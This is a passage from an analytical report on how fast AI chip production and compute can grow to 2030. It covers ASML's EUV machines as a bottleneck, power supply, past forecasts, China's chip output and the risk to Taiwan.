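Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029, once there are enough clean rooms, the machines inside them will limit output, above all ASML's EUV machines. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, then guides the light with extremely precise mirrors. Each machine costs $300–400 million.

Patel measures chips by the power of the data centres they fill, as much of the industry does. By his estimate, the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems require about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times:

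55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million passes

The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Most of the remainder is memory, at roughly five passes per wafer. Patel assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre, and can make another gigawatt of chips the next year.

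Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 of these machines. Patel expected ASML to deliver about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to a little over 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 700 machines could make the chips for 200 gigawatts of data centres a year. He estimated that America would add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the chips those 700 machines could make.

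### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time. Every recalculated total uses 275 as the number of machines at the start of 2026.

| Assumption | Ceiling in 2030, gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 200 |
| Phones, PCs and other products keep a third of EUV time | 133 |
| Machines delivered during 2030 don't count | 171 |
| ASML makes 110 machines a year from 2028 | 216 |
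| ASML's output grows 30% a year through 2030 | 247 |
| Machines average 100 wafers an hour | 267 |
| Machines average 150 wafers an hour | 400 |

The speed of the machines makes the biggest difference and is also the hardest number to check. ASML's specification for its newest standard model is 260 wafers an hour, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), which is three and a half times Patel's figure. The company expects about 330 by 2031. Such specifications are based on a fixed dose of light, and difficult layers need a higher dose, which slows the machine down. Many machines in use are also older and slower. Still, Patel doesn't explain the gap, and he says he left out future improvements in speed to keep things simple.

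Those improvements are substantial. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July that 30% more machines in 2027 would mean about 45% more wafer capacity, because the machines will be newer models. Each would therefore handle about 12% more wafers than those shipped in 2026. Fabs can also buy upgrades for the machines they already have.

Patel's estimate is also generous because, as he acknowledges, it gives every EUV machine in the world to AI. Reaching his ceiling of 200 gigawatts would require much besides EUV machines, including 11 million 3-nanometre wafers a year. The whole world made about 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for 2025's chips, so chipmakers would have to build fabs for the rest, and for 34 million wafers of memory.

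ASML could pass 100 EUV machines a year in 2028, roughly two years earlier than Patel expected. In July, ASML (2026) said it would make around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, or about 85. It was also looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring output to about 110. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company could do all this in its existing clean rooms.

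Some analysts took this as a sign that the bottleneck was easing. Sterling and Vifflin (2026), in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, quote a JPMorgan note saying that pessimists had called ASML "capacity-limited", yet the company was now all but promising 30% growth for two years. But three months later, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that even these increases wouldn't fully meet demand. ASML is now investigating a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

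Faster deliveries raise the limit on chip output only slowly, because most of the machines in use in 2030 will be there even without them. Under ASML's plans, the number in use would grow by about 25% a year, from about 340 at the end of 2026 to 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028.

Dylan Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that fabs could avoid EUV by going back to 7-nanometre chips, which don't need it. Nvidia's A100 was a 7-nanometre chip, and a Blackwell chip is only about three times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Part of that gain comes from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7-nanometre chip. Dylan Patel replied that raw speed understates the difference. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of a large model's work, so less data has to cross the slow links between chips. He estimates that Blackwell's advantage over Hopper is around 20-fold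 for some models.

That example partly supports the case for making AI chips on older processes. Hopper and Blackwell use closely related processes, so nearly all of the 20-fold gain must have come from design and networking. Patel accepts that some, but not all, of these improvements would carry over to older processes. He thinks companies might use those processes if computing power became valuable enough, despite the higher cost and power use.

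A new kind of memory, with cells stacked vertically, could also raise the limit on chip output considerably. It would produce many more bits per EUV pass, and memory uses around 40% of the passes in Patel's estimate. Memory makers hope to introduce it by the end of the decade or soon after, but fabs would need a lot of new equipment first.

### Why prices rise before output does

If factories can make only 30% more AI chips next year regardless of price, and buyers double their spending, the average price rises by 54% (2 / 1.3 = 1.54). Buyers would have received the same number of chips if they had raised their spending by only 30%. In the equation for the spending loop, *b* is close to zero for the spending beyond that 30% increase, at least in the first year.

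The clearest example is memory, where prices roughly tripled before any new fab opened. TSMC held its prices fairly steady for longer, but by October it was reportedly considering a 20% increase for packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). ASML's Dassen said strong demand gave the company more freedom to raise prices, although long lead times mean this will take a while to show up.

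AI chips have so far been less affected. Their performance per dollar nearly doubled in 2025 as Blackwell replaced Hopper, even though packaging and then memory were scarce. Nvidia had also reserved supplies early. Patel puts its long-term contracts at $90 billion and says it was negotiating three-year deals with the memory makers. Buyers without such contracts are more exposed.

Higher prices eventually increase output. They give memory makers the money and incentive to build, and they make it worthwhile to get more from existing equipment. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading machines already in fabs rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. Upgrades are one of the quickest ways to increase wafer output because they don't need a new clean room. New fabs take two years or more, and by then AI companies need to have earned the money to buy the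 chips those fabs make.

### Could AI and robots build more factories?

There is little public evidence yet that AI or robots have made fabs faster to build. Recent gains have come from more ordinary measures. ASML rearranged its clean rooms and worked with its suppliers. TSMC's contractors are working around the clock on nearly all its new plants, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), so robots would not add working hours at those plants.

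Automated vehicles have long carried wafers between machines in fabs. AI could still help by predicting breakdowns or finding the causes of defects, but the possible gains are limited, and each can be made only once. If EUV machines already run 90% of the time, eliminating every stoppage would increase their output by 11%. If 80% of a fab's dies work and AI raises that to 90%, the fab gets 12.5% more good dies.

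Faster construction would help more. With a two-year delay between earning money and getting new chips, the simple spending loop with *ab* = 1 grew 1.5-fold a year. Cutting the delay to one year raises that to 1.7-fold and shortens the doubling time from about 20 months to 15 or 16. But construction is only part of the delay. ASML assembles and tests each EUV machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it on several planes, then reassembles and retests it at the fab, which takes many months. Engineers then have to get the whole process to produce working chips.

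Elon Musk's Terafab will test how quickly a determined newcomer can set up chip production. Musk is building it in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla, and has talked of a million wafers a month, more than any company now makes with a single process. Sterling and Vifflin report that ASML's expansion plans allow for Terafab's needs. Patel thinks Musk could build a clean room in a year or two, but is much more doubtful about the manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge that TSMC, Intel and Samsung have built up over decades.

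Getting enough EUV machines would also be a problem. A million wafers a month is 12 million a year, about three and a half times the world's recent annual output of advanced logic wafers. If each wafer needed 20 EUV passes, the Terafab would need about 400 machines at the speeds Patel assumes. That is nearly five years of ASML's planned output for 2027, with nothing left for TSMC or the memory makers. The machines may turn out to be twice as fast as Patel assumes, but the Terafab would still need about 200, or nearly two and a half years of that output.

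AI and robots would have to speed up a fab's whole supply chain, as well as its construction, to multiply factories as in Forethought's chip production loop. ASML, which makes lithography machines, has more than ten thousand suppliers, counting the suppliers of its suppliers. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on them. He compares the work to a craft. A company can't train such people quickly, and a flaw in a single mirror can spoil the machine.

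This may also be where capable AI would eventually make the most difference. If the limit is a small number of people with rare skills, then once one robot learned those skills, they could be copied to a thousand others almost at once. The mirrors don't use scarce materials on a large scale, and the machines cost little compared with the value of the chips they make. Money alone hasn't removed the bottleneck because it takes time to train skilled workers and to build and test equipment, and AI could plausibly shorten both processes. But the robots would need far more precision than ordinary factory work requires, and they would have to learn from specialists who are already busy meeting current orders.

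Patel points out that robots need leading-edge chips because they have to run on little power, and these chips come from the same scarce supply that data centres use. He expects most of the planning to happen in data centres, with a smaller model on the robot to control its movements, which would reduce the demand for on-robot chips but not eliminate it. A large robot workforce would therefore take chips from other uses for two years or more before the first fab it built could replace them.

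## How long the growth can last

Robots are unlikely to build many fabs before 2029. Until then, the growth of AI compute depends on how fast existing suppliers expand and how much money and electricity their customers can find.

### Five more years at the current rate

If the world's installed stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 98 times as large after five years (2.5<sup>5</sup>), rising from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 2 billion at the end of 2030.

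Even the 2025 stock needs a lot of electricity. Epoch AI added up the rated power of the AI chips sold by then, multiplied it by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment, and got about 30 gigawatts (GW). That is close to New York State's peak demand. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, then

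growth in electricity use = 2.5 / 1.3 = 1.92 times a year

which is 26-fold over five years. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, the increase is 18-fold. AI chips would then need between 550 and 790 GW at full load. The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3,500 GW, so AI would need 15% to 22% of today's output. Actual consumption would be somewhat lower, since the chips don't all run at full load. On the same trend, AI would need all of today's output by 2033 or 2034.

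Money looks like the harder problem. A dollar buys about 32% more computing power each year, so for total computing power to keep growing 2.5 times a year, spending has to grow 1.89 times a year. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Four more years of such growth would bring it to about $13 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world output. All investment worldwide, including housing, roads and factories, is about a quarter of output.

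In the United States, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking has doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of GDP, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The extrapolation requires nearly four more doublings of AI capital spending worldwide. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Cheaper computing could reduce the spending needed. If performance per dollar nearly doubled every year, as it did in 2025, spending would have to grow only 1.3-fold a year, and AI capex would be about $3 trillion in 2030. But much of the 2025 gain came from the switch to Blackwell, and changes that large are uncommon.

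### How two earlier forecasts did

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* forecast that production of GPU dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. The forecast relied mainly on company statements to investors. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year. Epoch AI allowed for rising prices and estimated that volume would grow about 35%. AMD's expectations for data-centre chips implied growth of about 60% a year. TSMC also planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026.

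TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and Nvidia's output of dies doubled over the first three quarters of 2025. The top of Epoch AI's projected range was therefore about right, and the middle was too low. With chips improving by about 30% a year, the range implies that computing power would grow 1.7-fold to 2.6-fold a year. It actually grew 2.5-fold a year.

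The electricity forecast was further off. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the US to grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to roughly 30 GW in 2030. According to its data on chip imports, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US. That share of the 30 GW sold worldwide by the end of 2025 is about 20 GW, so the US already had most of the capacity expected for 2030, counting some chips that had been sold but were not yet running.

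AI 2027's compute forecast, which Romeo Dean published in April 2025, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. Dean multiplied two growth rates. He expected chip performance per area of silicon to grow 1.35-fold a year and the area of silicon produced to grow 1.65-fold. For the second rate, he assumed that packaging and memory capacity would double every year, then lowered the figure because the chips would become harder to make.

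| 2025 | AI 2027's forecast | Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power produced | 11 million H100e | about 13 million H100e |
| Stock at end of year | 18 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
| Growth of the stock | 2.1-fold | 3-fold |
| Electricity for the stock | 15 GW | 30 GW |

Dean's forecast for the stock looks more accurate than his forecast for growth because he started from a higher estimate for 2024. He was furthest off on electricity, assuming 750 watts per H100e, half of what Epoch AI's figures imply. The gap in computing power will probably widen this year, because Dean expected all companies together to produce 25 million H100e in 2026. In a comparison with Huawei, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output alone at 23 million.

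Dean also thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028, but TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity was already short in September 2026. He was right that wafers would become a constraint, which he expected to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027.

Both forecasts were too low, probably because suppliers plan cautiously and then expand faster when orders arrive. Current forecasts based on ASML's plans may be too low for the same reason. But in 2024 and 2025, AI chip designers could still take capacity from phones and PCs, and much less of that capacity remains.

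AI progress has not been faster than expected, even though there were more chips than predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI 2027 forecasters, estimates that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in their AI 2027 scenario. This estimate covers measures such as AI's effect on programming and no longer includes the compute predictions for late 2025.

### Newer forecasts

Several newer forecasts have growth slowing before 2030. The *Compute Forecast* of Europe 2031, a mid-2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects about 370 GW of AI data centres in 2031. Its growth rate falls from 3.4 times a year in the past to about 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because EUV machines limit chip production. An earlier version of the page attributes its 2030 figure of 300 GW to an update by the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027. In 2025 the same group expected 435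 GW by 2030.

The 1.25-fold growth is in gigawatts, and the chips will also do more computing per watt. With efficiency gains of 30% to 40%, computing power would still grow 1.6-fold to 1.75-fold in 2031.

Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) projects a 66-fold increase from 2.3 GW. The 2.3 GW figure must be based on a much narrower definition than Epoch AI's, since the New Carlisle site alone has 1.1 GW. From Epoch AI's base of 30 GW, 150 GW would be only a fivefold increase. The table applies the same base to each forecast.

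| Forecast | AI data centres in 2030 | Yearly growth in electricity | Implied yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 550–790 GW | 1.8–1.9 | 2.5 |
| AI 2027's group, in 2025 | 435 GW | 1.7 | 2.2–2.4 |
| The same group's update | 300 GW | 1.6 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Structure Research | 150 GW | 1.4 | 1.8–1.9 |

The International Energy Agency is more cautious. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that electricity use by AI data centres will triple in the near term, and it considers faster growth less likely because of shortages throughout the supply chain. If the tripling takes five years, electricity use grows by about 25% a year and computing power by perhaps 60% to 75% a year. The agency thinks demand could be higher after 2030, once investment has eased some of the shortages.

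Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia, based on supplies of high-bandwidth memory, gives a higher rate. Nvidia's output would rise from 23 million H100e in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's supply of that memory falls from 52% to 44%. If other companies' computing power per gigabyte improves as fast as Nvidia's, the whole industry would grow almost 2.3-fold a year.

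Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that compute, investment, hardware and energy will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, and the automation of research as a reason for faster growth. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay about training compute, argues that growth will be three to four times slower after 2027–2029. An increase in compute that took six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. If training compute now grows fivefold a year, it would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7 a year.

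### What a 200-gigawatt ceiling would allow

Dylan Patel's ceiling, which comes from the number of EUV machines, is 200 GW of new AI data centres a year in 2030. To see how much growth it leaves room for, one needs today's production in the same unit. Chips sold in 2025 had about two-thirds of the stock's computing power. Since newer chips need less electricity for the same work, they probably accounted for about 18 of the 30 GW. Production could then grow by

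(200 / 18)<sup>1/5</sup> = 1.62 times a year in gigawatts

and by 2.1 to 2.3 times a year in computing power, once efficiency gains of 30% to 40% are added. So the ceiling would allow production in 2030 to be roughly 40 to 60 times as high as in 2025, compared with 98 times on the current trend. If production stayed on that trend, it would reach 200 GW a year around 2029.

Other assumptions about EUV machines give different ceilings.

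| Production ceiling in 2030 | Yearly growth in gigawatts | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 133 GW (phones, PCs and other products keep a third of EUV time) | 1.49 | 1.9–2.1 |
| 200 GW (Patel's estimate) | 1.62 | 2.1–2.3 |
| 267 GW (machines average 100 wafers an hour) | 1.71 | 2.2–2.4 |
| 400 GW (machines average 150 wafers an hour) | 1.86 | 2.4–2.6 |

Only the fastest machines would keep production on the current trend until 2030. But the growth rates are close together, because a threefold difference in the ceiling, spread over five years, changes the yearly growth factor by only a quarter.

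Growth would slow further after 2030. About 100 new EUV machines a year would add roughly 15% to a total of 700. With efficiency gains of 30% a year, production would grow 1.5-fold a year, or a little more if the machines also got faster. The installed stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in 2031, because the stock at the end of 2030 would equal just under two years of production at the 2030 rate.

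Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW of AI compute, much less than the world's EUV machines could produce. It calculates that they could produce 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 GW if half their time went to AI. The forecast leaves some room for shortages of memory and packaging.

### Whether AI changes the limits

All these slowdown forecasts assume that the supply of machines, fabs or power plants will grow roughly as their makers plan. People who expect growth to accelerate usually accept the same bottlenecks for the next year or two. The two sides disagree about whether AI will be able to speed up chip research and factory construction before the current plans run out.

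If the number of EUV machines grew 15% in 2031, each machine would have to produce chips with 2.2 times as much total computing power as the year before to keep production growing 2.5-fold a year. Better chip designs normally contribute a factor of about 1.3. AI would have to supply the rest through faster machines, higher yields and further design improvements, or by building many more machines.

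AI 2027's compute forecast doesn't assume this will happen soon, although its scenario includes superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Dean expected AI's help with chip design to raise the efficiency of the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's that year, a gain of about 9%. He expected most of the gain to come from chips that AI companies design specifically for inference, and thought the companies would mostly use the AI researchers for other work.

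The group's more recent model also leaves out hardware automation, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, two of the three authors adjust for it by hand. They do so when estimating the time from AI that can replace a leading company's programmers to AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all mental work. In each simulated future, one author limits this transition to two, five or ten years, or sets no limit, with equal odds for each option. That author thinks automated hardware research makes a transition of more than five years quite unlikely.

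These adjustments are judgements made without a model of how AI would help Zeiss produce more mirrors or ASML produce more machines. Slowdown forecasts that extend ASML's plans to 2031 instead assume, without argument, that several more years of AI progress will do little to speed up machine production. That assumption seems safe for 2028 but much less safe for 2031.

### Power plants, grids and neighbours

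Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. In 2024 an H100 cost about $17,000 for each kilowatt it needed, including cooling and other equipment, while a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture. Epoch AI calculated that paying for all their own power plants and fuel would add only about 20% to AI developers' hardware costs. It expected this to rise to 40% by 2030 because it assumed chips would get cheaper faster than they got more efficient. Lately price and efficiency have improved at about the same rate, so a figure near 20% seems more likely.

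The delays matter more. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, and a transformer can take up to two years to arrive. New power plants in the US have waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines typically take about ten years. Many companies therefore generate power at the data centre while they wait for the grid.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model to estimate that a one-year delay reduces the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data centre, worth about $10 billion, by $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity reduces it by $441 million, so a company should be willing to pay twice the normal price for power if it can open a year earlier. The paper also found that an American data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 22 in the United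 Arab Emirates and two to three years in most of the other countries studied.

Determined buyers can get around many obstacles. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported on shortages of Chinese electrical parts, and other outlets cited its article to claim that half of the American data center capacity planned for that year would be late or cancelled. SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, disputes this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* used Meta's Hyperion as an example of a very large site with a lead time of four to five years, and expected it in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects it to be running at the start of 2028.

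The amount of construction could still become a problem. If the world added 200 GW of AI data centres in 2030 and the US kept its 72% share, American companies would need more than 140 GW of new power supply that year. During the gas boom between 2000 and 2010, the US added an average of 25 GW a year. Electricity could therefore limit growth before EUV machines do, at least in America. Companies could build more data centres abroad, but other countries would then have to expand their power supply just as abruptly.

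The power available at a single site is also limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW by June 2030, which is more power than the 6.8 GW capacity of America's largest power station, the Grand Coulee Dam. Developers could instead train a model across several sites. They have even more freedom with inference, which Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes is naturally spread across many places.

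Local residents increasingly object to data centres nearby. In November 2026, Political Wire reported that American voters had sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. When a town rejects a data centre, the developer usually builds it elsewhere after some delay, so these votes probably had little direct effect on how much capacity is built worldwide. Statewide restrictions would have a larger effect, particularly in Texas, where developers have been able to build quickly.

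### China's chips and the risk to Taiwan

So far, US export controls have affected who gets AI chips more than how many the world makes. TSMC and the memory makers are selling nearly everything they can produce, so a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China goes to another buyer. The controls do reduce China's own output. Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, with a combined computing power of 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

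Huawei's main shortage is memory. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of this year's chips use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China. Chinese firms had built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, but Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year.

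China has more room to expand production of logic chips. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, could make about 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 80,000 in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies a month.

Epoch AI uses two factors to compare Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028 China's memory makers will have expanded, and Nvidia will have only 11 times as much HBM. But Nvidia's chips will have improved enough to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, which leaves a gap of about 100 times. Huawei would make around a million H100e that year.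 Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running agents, the 2028 gap is only about 32 times.

Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is about as much as the world produced in 2025, but too little to change the global growth rate much.

Chinese computing power is also expensive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100e at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, compared with about $50,000 at New Carlisle. China could add computing power far more quickly through imports than from its own factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. If Nvidia made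 those H200s with capacity diverted from better chips, the world's total computing power would fall slightly.

A conflict over Taiwan would do much more damage than any of these restrictions. Nearly all leading AI chips depend on TSMC's plants there, so a war or a blockade could cut off most of the supply of new AI chips outside China almost at once. Installed chips elsewhere would keep running. But without new ones, the world's stock would be 40% of what the trend of 2.5-fold annual growth would have produced after one year, and 16% after two.

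Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but redesigning the chips for their processes and building more fabs would take years. None of the growth rates above allow for a conflict, and production figures can't show how likely one is.

### Agreed limits on AI

Governments or companies could also deliberately slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's forecasts explicitly assume that they won't, and describe what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. The group has also published AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario built around an international agreement to slow down.

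An agreement's effect on chip production would depend on what it limited. A cap on the size of training runs would leave customers free to use existing models, so AI companies might keep buying chips for inference. A cap on chip production would be more direct, and fairly easy to check, because so few companies make EUV machines, HBM and leading-edge logic. But it would take effect slowly, because the stock of chips keeps growing for some years after production levels off.

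An agreement that later collapsed might delay growth more than reduce it. If chipmakers kept building fabs while the agreement held, they could expand output quickly afterwards. If they stopped, ASML's suppliers would lose orders and perhaps staff, and would need years to recover.

### Three outcomes and their early signs

Growth of 2.5 times a year could continue to 2030 if EUV machines are about twice as fast as Patel assumes and companies keep funding it. The trend implies production of about 83 million H100e in 2027, up from 33 million in 2026. The five hyperscalers would have to raise their capex from $770 billion to roughly $1.45 trillion. Current projections for 2027 are only a little over $1 trillion, but forecasters raised their estimate for 2026 by half between January and July, so the 2027 projections could rise too. ASML would also have to go ahead with its larger increase for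 2028.

According to *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026), a report by the energy analysts Enverus proposes tracking five such signals every quarter, including orders for EUV machines and how fully packaging lines are used. Orders are more useful for looking ahead because a machine takes many months to arrive and start work, while packaging use mostly shows where the shortage is now.

Slower growth seems more likely by 2030, with production rising about twofold a year and then perhaps 1.5-fold. Most of the forecasts and the 200-gigawatt ceiling suggest roughly this, although earlier forecasters underestimated how fast suppliers would expand. The first sign would be four consecutive quarters in which sales of computing power were less than double those of a year earlier. A shorter dip, like the possible one Epoch AI sees in recent sales, could just result from the switch to Nvidia's Rubin.

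If growth slowed, prices would help identify the cause. If a shortage of factories or power plants were limiting growth, chip prices and GPU rents would rise, as rents did in early 2026. If demand were weakening, rents would fall and companies would try to get out of their compute contracts. The cause matters because suppliers have reason to build more during a shortage and to stop building during a glut.

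Acceleration would be hard to spot in chip sales at first. Most of the fabs that will supply chips in 2027 and 2028 already exist or are under construction, so AI could raise output in those years mainly through better designs and higher yields. Fast growth at the largest data centres is also poor evidence of acceleration, because a company can build a bigger site without anyone making more chips.

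Lead times would shorten earlier. Large-scale production might start six months after tape-out instead of a year, or a fab might open in one year instead of two or three. ASML might get a new machine working in weeks. Performance per dollar would also have to improve by well over 32% a year across more than one generation of chips, since a single good generation such as Blackwell can improve that much without any help from AI.
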